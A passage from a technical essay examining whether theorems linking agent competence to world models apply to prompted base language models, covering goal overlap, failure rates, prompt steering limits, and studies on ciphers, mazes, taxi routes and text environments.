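Lowering the temperature changes the policy even though the prompt and weights stay the same, so a theorem would apply to the model together with its decoding rule.

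### Reasoning before acting

A prompt can also ask the model to compare its options before choosing. Suppose the model correctly writes that the safe button has better odds 80% of the time, and then presses it in 95% of those cases. In the remaining cases it presses the safe button 40% of the time, as before. Overall, it then presses the safe button 84% of the time and also wins 84% of the time, and δ falls from 0.27 to 0.07.

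This could help even if few authors choose well, because people who have just written that one option is better usually take it. It could also help with the sacrifice in the chess example if the model writes out the follow-up before choosing its first move.

But the model's written reasoning is also one of its own actions, so Ortega and colleagues' problem can return. The comparison only uses information already in the prompt if the prompt states the odds, but if the model makes up a figure for the risky button, it may treat that figure as a fact in the rest of the text.

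Asking a base model to reason is still prompt conditioning. Post-training taught the Qwen3 models to use their thinking mode, so that mode is not a clean example of prompt conditioning.

### Training on results

Zhu points out that imitation has no explicit mechanism for improving on the behaviour in the data. Post-training on outcomes adds one. In a simple version, developers let the model play the two-button game, keep only the games it won, train it on those games and repeat.

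If the model learns the selected games perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of pressing safe by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The share of safe presses rises from 40% to 55%, 68% and 80% over the first three rounds, and reaches 93% after five, when δ is about 0.03. The prompt no longer needs to record a win, because the plain goal now leads to the safe button.

The same process can fix the chess example. The first round removes every sacrifice with a bad follow-up, so in later rounds the sacrifice wins 95% of the time, while the quiet move still wins 60%. After six rounds, the sacrifice is the more likely first move.

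The model had the ability it needed in both examples, since it already pressed the safe button sometimes and occasionally played the sacrifice correctly. But this training changes the weights, so it is not prompt conditioning.

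## Do finite and correlated prompts defeat the argument?

World-model theorems assume competence at many goals. A base model is trained on only a finite amount of text, and the goals that people write about overlap heavily. Thousands of requests to get a machine running, for example, require much the same knowledge. Someone could therefore accept that prompts specify goals and still doubt that they specify enough different ones for the theorems to apply.

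Finiteness is a weak objection to the argument, but overlap between prompts is a serious one that changes what the theorems can show about a language model.

### How many goals are enough?

The world of 20 states and 5 actions from earlier has 2,000 transition probabilities. Suppose an outsider uses 50 goals for each one, where every goal concerns fifty attempts at the same action but sets a different threshold. That makes 100,000 prompts, which a program could write and submit. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues then guarantees an error of at most 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.3, if the failure rate δ is 0.1.

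The outsider could use far fewer questions by choosing each one based on the last answer. The maintenance robot presses red when the threshold is low and green when it is high, so the outsider can start in the middle and halve the range each time. Six questions are enough to find two neighbouring thresholds with red at the lower one and green at the higher. That pair is enough for the proof, even if the robot's answers switch back and forth at other thresholds. Covering the whole world then takes 12,000 prompts. The robot still has to be competent at all 100,000 goals, since the outsider might ask about any of them.

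A finite set of goals limits precision. Fifty answers of this kind can switch from red to green in only 51 places, so they can determine a probability only to about the nearest 0.02. This hardly matters, because the theorem's result is only approximate.

The number of goals grows with the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10 million transition probabilities, which would take 500 million prompts at 50 prompts per probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so we would not run out of prompts. But nobody could watch a model carry out 500 million long plans, so in a large world we would have to rely on a sample.

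Depth is a bigger problem than number. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent that falls short of the best possible policy can't keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every depth. Their proof covers deterministic agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. They take a goal at which the agent falls short and require the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the start each time. An agent with 95% of the best possible chance of achieving the goal once has at most 49% of the best possible chance of achieving it 14 times in a row.

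This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth. But it does mean that asking deeper questions can make the guarantee worse. Suppose an agent keeps 99% of the best possible chance with each extra sub-goal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. For a transition with probability 0.3:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Error bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
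| 100 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

The best guarantee comes at a depth of about 100. For an agent that keeps only 95% with each sub-goal, the bound never falls much below 0.25, which is worse than the error from guessing 0.5. In a real model, small failures that compound like this are likely to matter long before the limited number of prompts does.

### Can text steer a fixed model that far?

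Having enough prompts doesn't help if the model can't respond to them differently. Its weights stay the same, so the range of its responses depends on how much the text alone can change what it does.

The attention mechanism puts some limits on what a prompt can do. An attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens in its context. Extra tokens at the start of a prompt can draw weight away from the others, but within that layer they can't change the ratios between the other tokens' weights. If a head gives "jammed" a weight of 0.6 and "belt" 0.2, and the added tokens take half of the total, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1, still three to one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analyse this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They conclude that a prompt can bring out skills a model already has, but may fail to teach it a task that needs a new attention pattern. The limit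 is looser in a deep network, because a change in one layer's output also changes what later layers attend to.

The same three researchers later proved a much more optimistic result, that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function if it gets the right prefix (*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, 2024). However, the prefix may consist of arbitrary vectors, most of which don't correspond to any word. So although any limit on steering with vectors also applies to words, this result might not.

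Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to ordinary prompting in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*. They construct a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the function and the transformer can write out intermediate steps. The prompt works as a program, so a prompt that made this transformer run a factory well would have to contain the relevant facts about the factory, or a way to work them out.

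Both of these positive results use weights that the researchers designed for the purpose. They show that fixed weights are no obstacle in principle, but not how far text can steer a network trained to predict web pages.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) studied trained models, including Falcon-7b and Llama-7b. For passages from Wikipedia, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was any of the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Short prompts could sometimes make even a very unlikely token the most likely one.

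So text can strongly influence a trained model's next token. But the search program was given the target token, and a prompt found by searching for text that makes a model write "green" provides no evidence about the model's knowledge. The theorems require a model that reads a goal and works out for itself whether to write "green" or "red".

Short prompts help the argument for a world model because they can carry little information. Suppose that each of the 100 combinations of state and action in the small world has one unknown success rate, which could be any of ten values. Specifying all the rates takes about 332 bits, but ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 156 bits. If a model answered every goal correctly after the same ten-token introduction, and the goals themselves revealed nothing about the rates, much of the information would have to be in its weights. A prompt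 of several pages could include all the rates, and the model would then need only to read them.

### A thousand prompts, one inequality

Suppose button A frees a jammed belt 60% of the time and button B 30% of the time. People can ask for a running belt in endless ways, such as "Get the belt moving", "The lorry arrives in ten minutes, so start the line", or either request in French. A model that always presses A makes the better choice every time. An outsider who sees its choices on a thousand such prompts learns only that A works more often than B, which was already clear after one. Pressing A would also be the better choice if the rates were 6% and 3%, or 100% and 99%.

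If every pair of rates was equally likely beforehand, that inequality rules out half of them. A few different goals can do much better. In each of these, the model can choose between making a single press of A work and doing something with B:

| The alternative with B | Its chance of success | The model goes for |
|---|---|---|
| One press works | 0.30 | A |
| At least one of two presses works | 0.51 | A |
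| At least one of three presses works | 0.66 | B |

Only one-twelfth of all possible pairs of rates fit these three answers. So three varied goals reveal much more than a thousand repetitive ones.

Rates of 60% and 30% give the same three answers as rates of 6% and 2.5%, so the outsider still can't tell them apart. This is because all three goals compare the buttons only with each other. To find out how often A works, the outsider needs a goal that weighs A's successes against its failures. Cifuentes's construction uses four such goals to place a probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

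The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of what a model must have learned. Goal coverage (the set of transitions on which success depends) is better, but the choices also have to be close enough to determine the probabilities of those transitions. Most requests in ordinary text probably don't involve such close choices. If someone asks for the light to be on, pressing the switch is right whether it works 99% or 60% of the time.

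### What does a wrong belief cost?

Overlap among goals also means that ignorance of anything unusual adds little to an agent's average failure rate. If a transition matters to a share q of the goals in a collection, two agents that differ only in whether they are right about it do equally well on all the other goals. On the goals that depend on it, their failure rates differ by at most 1, so being wrong about the transition raises the average failure rate by at most q.

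If only one prompt in a thousand involves the fuse, a model with no information about fuses can still have an average failure rate of 0.001 or less. A tester is also likely to miss the gap, because a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none about the fuse.

The actual cost is usually much lower than q, because being wrong costs little when the alternatives are close. Nayebi gives an exact formula for a choice between two alternatives. The failure rate is the probability of choosing the worse one, multiplied by the gap between their chances of success as a share of the better chance. If the agent always chooses the worse one:

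| Chances of the two alternatives | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.89 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.57 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.18 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.04 |

The choices that would reveal a probability most precisely are the ones an agent can most afford to get wrong.

Suppose the maintenance robot estimates that the reset works 50% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. On the ten goals about ten attempts, it presses the wrong button only at thresholds three and four. Its average failure rate on those ten goals is about 0.13. If one goal in a hundred is about the reset, this large mistake adds only 0.0013 to the robot's overall failure rate. Mistakes about rare subjects likewise add little to the average loss in next-token training.

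This doesn't refute Theorem 1, which assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, but it shows why good results on ordinary prompts are weak evidence that a model meets that assumption. Four papers from 2026 make weaker assumptions that are closer to what a tester could hope to establish.

### Guarantees for one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time because success in a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. For an agent with δ below one half, the earlier formula limits the error to order 1/n plus order δ, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

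In their main goals, unlike those in Theorem 1, the agent chooses between getting exactly r successes and getting exactly r + 1. If a reset works 30% of the time, the chance of exactly 14 successes in fifty attempts is 0.119, and the chance of exactly 15 is 0.122. An agent that picks 14 therefore loses less than 3% of its chance of success. With δ = 0.1, the agent may err on that choice and on the choice between 15 and 16, but on no others. The estimate of the reset's success rate is then 0.284, 0.304 or 0.324, all close to the true 0.3.

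The n in their formula counts attempts, and a goal with n attempts has a depth of 2n + 1, so their bound for fifty attempts should be compared with Theorem 1 at a depth of 101. With δ = 0.1, their bound is about 0.04 and Theorem 1's is 0.07. The advantage also disappears as δ grows. At δ = 0.2, their bound is 0.09 and Theorem 1's is still 0.07. This happens because a choice between exactly 14 and exactly 15 is always close, so a careless agent can go wrong on many more of these goals. The new bound improves on Theorem 1 only for agents that are already very good at the transition in question.

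Certification requires the true probability, which Lu and colleagues think a tester could realistically get from a simulator or a log of past interactions. The tester would then already know the facts about the world and would use the test to learn about the agent. The procedure checks only the agent's first actions, so it would also pass an agent that chose the right alternative and then carried out the plan badly.

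They prove that behaviour alone can't establish competence. If an agent is incompetent at some set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would be competent. A robot that always presses green is incompetent if the reset works 30% of the time, but would be perfect if the reset never worked. Someone who sees only its choices can't tell which of these worlds it is in. Similarly, a tester can't take a language model's consistent answers as proof of knowledge without checking at least some of them against the facts.

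Their experiments show a possible use for certification. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions their procedure had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and then the door by nearly optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. As in the earlier experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent planned with an explicit model, so the result shows only that the procedure can find the accurate parts of a model that is known to exist.

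### Competence on average

Nayebi's average-case theorem assumes only a low average failure rate, δ̄, over all transitions and thresholds. The result also covers agents that choose at random, and it bounds the average error of the recovered model:

average error ≤ 2t × average of √(P(1 − P)/n) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

Here n is the number of attempts, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The number γ, between 0 and ½, sets how close a choice must be to count as a near-tie, and anyone using the bound can pick the γ that minimizes the bound.

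Take a world of 20 states in which every action has five possible outcomes, each with probability 0.2. With 1,000 attempts per goal and an average failure rate of 0.01, the bound is about 0.026, ignoring the last term. An error of that size is larger than it seems, because most of the 2,000 transitions in this world are impossible. For each state and action, the 20 probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability is 0.05. Estimating a probability of zero for every transition would therefore give an average error of 0.05.

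The same problem affects the measure of competence. A robot that always presses green, the button for "at most k successes", and then makes the required attempts chooses correctly for every impossible transition and for most thresholds on possible ones. Even with very long goals, its average failure rate is just under 0.05. It therefore appears to be 95% competent across tens of thousands of goals, although it has no information about the world.

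The proof still holds, because the bound is always larger than δ̄ and so never guarantees that such a robot has an accurate model. But the example shows how low an average failure rate must be before it is evidence of one: below 0.05 with 20 states, and below 0.001 with 1,000. When many goals share the same easy answer, a robot can have an excellent average that reveals very little about its model. In the results for partially observed worlds, Nayebi guards against this by requiring that each of the two answers be clearly right on a reasonable share of the tests.

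A small average error can also hide large individual errors. An average error of 0.026 over 2,000 transitions could include a hundred probabilities that are each wrong by 0.5.

Another of the paper's results is more encouraging for prompts. Nayebi first shows that simple bets on whether an event will happen don't reveal its probability. If the event is more likely than not in two worlds, every such bet has the same best answer in both, even if the probabilities differ. The thousand prompts have the same problem. But the agent's choices do reveal the probability if it can choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with known odds.

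Suppose the chance of winning the lottery is 5% in the first question, 15% in the second, and so on up to 95%. An agent that knows the reset works 30% of the time bets on the reset in the first three questions and takes the lottery in the other seven, so the outsider estimates the reset's chance of working as 3/10. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a perfect agent (δ̄ = 0), the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. If δ̄ is 0.01, it is at most 0.15.

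These questions are short, and a prompt such as "Would you rather bet that the belt starts, or that a die lands on five or six?" is natural because people write about odds, wagers and forecasts. The lottery provides a fixed standard of comparison, which the proof of Theorem 1 has to construct from long runs of successes and failures. The goals that reveal a probability therefore don't have to be as long or as strange as those in Theorem 1, although some of the choices still have to be close. This seems the most promising way to apply such results to a language model, provided that the bets concern real events and a tester checks how they turn out.

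### Goals in words, and failures that come together

Khetarpal and colleagues come closest to the language-model case because they consider agents that receive their goals in words. They focus on a robot arm that moves blocks on a table. Picking up an uncovered red block works in nearly every task, whether the arm has to build a tower or clear the table. Stacking blocks in a certain order matters only in some tasks. The partial world model in their theorem covers only the reliable actions, such as picking up the uncovered block.

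In this setting, overlap between goals helps the argument. If nearly every task requires picking up an uncovered block, q is close to 1 for that transition, and an agent that was wrong about it would fail at nearly every task. Similar goals depend on the same small part of the world, so the agent has to know that part well.

Their bound has two parts. Let ζ be the largest shortfall in the chance of success that counts as acceptable, and f the probability that the agent exceeds it on a random task. Then for any ε above zero,

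probability that the error is at least φ + ε ≤ ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ)

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(f(1 − f)). If ζ and f are both 0.1 and the depth is 50, there is at most a 19% chance that the error exceeds 0.18. At a depth of 200, the chance that it exceeds 0.14 is below 0.01%.

These probabilities fall so fast because the agent's failures on different tasks are assumed to be independent, which is hard to believe when the goals overlap. When asked about fifty attempts, the robot that thinks the reset works half the time, when it really works 30% of the time, presses the wrong button at every threshold from 15 to 24. These ten failures occur together because they have the same cause. If there is a 10% chance that a model learned the wrong rate in training, the chance of a large error stays at about 10% no matter how many questions the outsider asks about the reset.

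Khetarpal and colleagues also used a pretrained language model to plan block-moving tasks in simulation. In one version, the model predicted the result of any action. In the other, it first listed the actions that seemed possible, and the search considered only those. With three blocks, the restricted version finished the task in five steps on average, while the unrestricted version did not finish within ten. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 for the restricted version and −0.84 for the unrestricted one. These averages come from only four runs. The experiment shows that a partial model can be more useful for planning than an unreliable full one, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers prompted the model directly for its predictions instead of recovering them from its choices.

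### When the prompt doesn't identify the world

A prompt often doesn't specify which of several possible worlds the model is dealing with. Suppose the same lever has opposite effects in two factories, and the model is prompted to move the belt up without being told which factory it is in. It has to infer the factory from what happens. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must keep in memory then. For a prompted model with fixed weights, that memory comes from the text in its context window.

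Their main theorem concerns two worlds that lead the agent to the same state but require different actions there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both worlds must have different memory contents at that state in each. Suppose the agent always reaches the lever, a wrong choice there loses 0.8, and the agent's overall shortfall is at most 0.05 in each world. Ignoring any discount for delay, the distance between the two distributions of memory contents is then at least 0.875, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

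The argument depends on the goals requiring different actions. If pulling the lever down is good enough in both factories for every stated goal, the agent can succeed without telling the factories apart. Overlapping goals therefore limit what a model needs to learn from its context, just as they limit what it needs to store in its weights.

A further theorem gives conditions for recovering the transitions from the agent's memory. It assumes that the memory contains enough information to predict, for every action, how well the agent could do at a particular set of one-step goals. If those predictions are off by at most ε₁, and the goals can express the relevant differences between outcomes to within ε₂, the recovered transitions are off by at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂). But an agent that can predict how every action would score on each of these goals already has something close to a world model, so the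 assumption contains much of the conclusion. Ordinary competence doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" actions are swapped in half of the episodes. All results are averages over eight training runs:

| Agent | Success rate | Errors in predicting the next state at the fork | Errors when ignoring the agent's memory |
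|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees the last few steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, also told which version it is in | 78% | 0% | 52% |

Agents with memory did far better than the agent without it. After they had tried one arm of the fork and come back, a simple classifier could read the version of the world from their internal activity with at least 97% accuracy. On first arrival the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for each version, which never needs to try the wrong arm. No agent in ForkWorld can match that policy on first arrival, so the experiment illustrates the idea without strictly meeting the theorem's conditions.

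The table also shows that the three agents with memory rank differently by success than by how much of the world can be read from their memory. The agent that saw the last few steps succeeded most often, but its memory was the least useful for predicting what would happen next. The recurrent network that was told the version had a memory from which every transition could be read without error, yet it failed in more than a fifth of its episodes. With eight runs, the differences in success rate may be partly noise.

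### What competence at overlapping goals can show

Because prompts overlap, a base model that handles a huge number of them need not have an accurate model of its whole environment. But if it is competent at a set of goals that require sufficiently close choices, its behaviour encodes the transitions on which those goals depend. The encoding is less accurate for transitions that matter to a smaller share of the goals.

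This can be put in numbers by combining the share q with the result about lotteries. Failure rates are never negative, so if the average over all goals is δ̄, the average over a group that makes up a share q of them is at most δ̄/q. Suppose a model answers ten lottery questions about each of several machines, and that some machines come up much more often than others. Its average failure rate over all the questions is 0.001:

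| Subject | Share of the questions | Failure rate on that subject is at most | Typical error in the probability is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 90% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Fuse | 9% | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| Emergency generator | 1% | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The outsider gets a good estimate for the belt, a rough one for the fuse and almost nothing for the generator, even though the model's overall record is excellent. Another million questions in the same proportions would leave the last row unchanged, so anyone who wanted to know about the generator would have to ask more about it specifically.

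A partial world model can still support goals that nobody has tested. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents trained on simple tasks could acquire a world model that helps them with many others. When coverage is incomplete, the same reasoning applies to new goals that need only familiar transitions. A model that encodes how often the reset and the fuse work has the information needed for choosing which to try first, even if no earlier prompt mentioned both. But it may not use that information, as the failures of small transformers on combined functions suggest.

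The theorems don't establish what the model has learned about everything else. A base model may have been trained on the generator's manual and learned exactly how the generator behaves, but its success with belts is not evidence that it has.

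## How even is the competence of actual models across prompted goals?

Finding out whether a real language model is competent at a suitable set of goals requires measurement. The ideal study would use one model in one environment and vary only the sentence in the prompt that states the goal. Some goals would involve close choices, such as freeing the belt more than three times in ten attempts. The model would carry out each plan many times, and the researchers would compare its success rate with the best possible one, then repeat the test with deeper goals.

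Measuring how even a model's competence is across goals takes many runs. Suppose a perfect agent would always achieve a certain goal, and a model achieves it in ten attempts out of ten. At the 95% confidence level, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Thirty successes out of thirty lower that limit to about 10%, so checking fifty goals this well takes 1,500 runs at each depth.

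No published study seems to do all of this with a language model. Several do part of it, but nearly always with post-trained models, so they provide only indirect evidence about base models.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

The unevenness is easiest to see in tasks that differ only in how often people write about them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained on internet text would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both post-trained. The scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful.

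One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on message boards). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The prompt always stated the shift and included a worked example. The wrong answers could be fluent, as when GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12 and produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

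Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into a made-up variant | 13% |

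The difficulty of sorting in reverse doesn't seem to explain the gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending (82%) and descending (80%) order. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in web text, while alphabetical order is mentioned roughly 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. This is good evidence that frequency matters, although McCoy and colleagues had to estimate it from public collections of web text because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. Frequency also doesn't fully predict accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the collection they used, but GPT-4 did worse on it (51%) than on shifts of 1 and 3.

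Each of these tasks has a right answer that a perfect agent would always give, so the failure rate δ is the share of wrong answers. It is 0.18 for a shift of 1 and 0.98 for a shift of 2. A model's average score therefore depends on how the goals are weighted. GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 uncommon shifts, so its average over the 25 possible shifts is at most 11%. If nine in ten requests used one of the three common shifts (an invented figure), its average over requests would be about 63%.

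The failures also don't show that GPT-4 lacked the necessary knowledge. A shift of 2, like a shift of 1, requires only knowing the alphabet and how to count.

Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was as a piece of text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. An agent could therefore be less accurate when the right action is an unusual thing to write. The goals in the proof of Theorem 1 should be less affected, because "red" and "green" are both ordinary words. A tester can also swap the two colours to check that the model isn't biased towards one of them.

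### Models trained to reason

A follow-up a year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did about as well on the rare versions of the five tasks as on the common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy and from first letters with 100% accuracy.

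A difference might not show in scores this close to perfect, so they made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, the model decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a very likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely. Cipher accuracy still varied greatly with the likelihood of the answer, from 47% to 92%.

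Some of the difference had shifted from accuracy to token use. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, even though it nearly always got both right. On three of the five tasks, however, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. Using extra tokens is harmless when they are plentiful, but it could cause failures in a long plan with a limited token budget.

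Better instructions can close part of the gap without new training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating task instructions on the same ciphers, mostly with older models. The generated instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, but GPT-4o got worse, often because it gave "s" and "t" the wrong positions in the alphabet. So at least one model could decode uncommon shifts better than its answers to a plain prompt suggested. A tester who tries only one prompt may therefore mistake a poor prompt for a lack of competence.

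### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A prompt can also describe an environment whose rules differ from the usual ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models altered versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. The models usually did much worse, though often better than chance.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove this weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had learned:

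| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with contrary premises |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% |

Based partly on the models' written reasoning, the paper concludes that the models recited what they had memorized and ignored the new premise. The altered problems may also have been harder in other ways, and larger models may do better on them.

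This kind of failure could even be informative for the world-model theorems. The earlier worry was that an outsider might recover a number that the model had just read in the prompt. But suppose the prompt gives a 30% success rate for the reset, and the model's choices fit a rate of 80%. The 80% can't have come from the prompt, so the model probably got it from training. That rate would also be wrong for this factory, and the model would fail at many goals there.

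Even a current model that knows the rules can fail on unfamiliar problems. Retrograde chess asks the solver to work out which legal moves could have led to a given position. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a post-trained OpenAI model, two attempts at each of twelve such tasks. It failed to produce the required final answer in 22 of 24 attempts. When it could run code, it failed in 18 of 24. Some failed answers ruled out legal histories or treated a temporarily blocking piece as if it could never move.

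Pricope suggests that web text contains few explanations of this kind of reasoning. That is plausible, but the tasks are also hard, and the study included no equally hard familiar problems for comparison. A cleaner test would keep a problem the same and rename its actions. If the prompt replaces "press reset" with a nonsense word and defines it, the best possible success rate stays the same, so a lower score must come from the unfamiliar wording.

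### Routes and detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa and colleagues, is the base-model study that comes closest to the setting of the theorems. They trained a transformer only to predict the next token in records of taxi routes through New York, so it is a base model in the strict sense, although its training data are much narrower than web text. Each pair of a starting point and a destination works as a prompted goal, and all the goals share one environment, the street map.

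The model nearly always produced valid routes. But when the researchers forced it to make a turn it had not chosen, it often failed to find a valid route from there to the destination. The map they reconstructed from its routes included streets that don't exist.

The goals in Theorem 1 include detours, because they can specify actions as well as places. For example, "turn left now, then eventually reach the station" is a goal of depth two, and longer detours are deeper goals of the same kind. A model that always follows its own good route can succeed at every goal that names only a destination without knowing the side streets, but if it gets lost after a forced left turn, it fails at other goals in the set.

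Checking only whether a plan ends in the right place can miss errors in its steps. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), which adapts the measures of Vafa and colleagues to language models trained on example plans, cites earlier evidence that models sometimes invent intermediate steps even when the plan reaches the goal. In a theorem's environment, an invented step would not happen, so a tester has to run the plan or check each step against the rules.

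### One model in many mazes

Failures are easier to measure in a grid, where the best policy is known. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, to move through mazes one step at a time. The model reasons before answering, so it is post-trained. The prompt showed the whole maze as text. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to dense walls. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, and each attempt could last at most 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

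The researchers checked whether each move was one that a perfect agent could have made:

| Size of maze | Best moves | Density of walls | Best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0 (open) | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 1.0 (densest) | 66.6% |

These percentages can't be converted directly into δ. An agent that takes a wrong step in a maze usually loses only time, because it can step back. If the goal is to reach a cell "eventually", with no deadline, even an agent that moved at random would succeed, so its δ would be zero. The step limit makes this test stricter than the theorem's simplest goals. But every move has a predictable result, so the test contains none of the close choices that would reveal a probability. The prompt also includes the map, so success shows little about what the model learned in pretraining.

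The study is more useful as evidence about evenness. Arghal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start with the goal. Of these changes, the swap is the closest to changing the goal in a fixed environment, and the model seems to have handled both directions about equally well. This is much better than the cipher scores would suggest, though all the tasks here are of one familiar kind.

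Irrelevant objects did influence the model. One maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from training text in which keys help players progress in games. If so, the model was partly following the goal in the prompt and partly what usually happens in such text, as Carlini's chess model did when it copied the Bongcloud.

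To examine why the model made wrong moves, they also trained a small network to read each cell's contents from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps were blurry but usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded maze. This suggests that the model often pursued the stated goal with a faulty picture of the maze.

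That figure probably overstates how often the map explains a wrong move, because several moves can be equally good in an open maze, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The share also fell to 37% in the densest mazes, where fewer moves are equally good. Changing the model's internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change its moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the decoded map. The map also records only where things are, which is the weaker sense of "world model".

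All of this concerns mazes the model could see in full. Arghal and colleagues chose them partly because language models, including the leading ones, had done badly when they could see only part of the maze, often retracing their steps for no reason.

### Good agents that predict badly

If competent agents must encode how their environment works, we might expect the best agents to be the best at predicting it. Li and colleagues measured both abilities in the same text environments. For GPT-5, a post-trained model, the results were:

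| Environment | Tasks completed | Responses predicted exactly, no examples | The same, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 91% | 35% | 67% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 68% | 13% | 49% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| WebShop | 51% | 46% | 66% |

GPT-5 completed more tasks in ALFWorld and SciWorld than any of the other six models, but when given no examples, it was the worst of the seven at predicting how those two environments would respond. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted 45% of ALFWorld's responses but completed only 8% of its tasks.

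This doesn't contradict the theorems. They imply that the transitions can be determined from a competent agent's choices, but the agent may still describe them badly when asked. The predictions also had to match the real response word for word, and three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's score in ALFWorld. GPT-5 can't have learned much about kitchens from three examples, so it probably learned how the environment's responses are worded.

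The tasks may also depend on only a few transitions. Every model completed at least 97% of the TextWorld tasks, but without examples, none predicted more than 18% of the responses. Some of that gap is due to wording, but a player can also finish a text adventure without knowing what would have happened in rooms it didn't enter.

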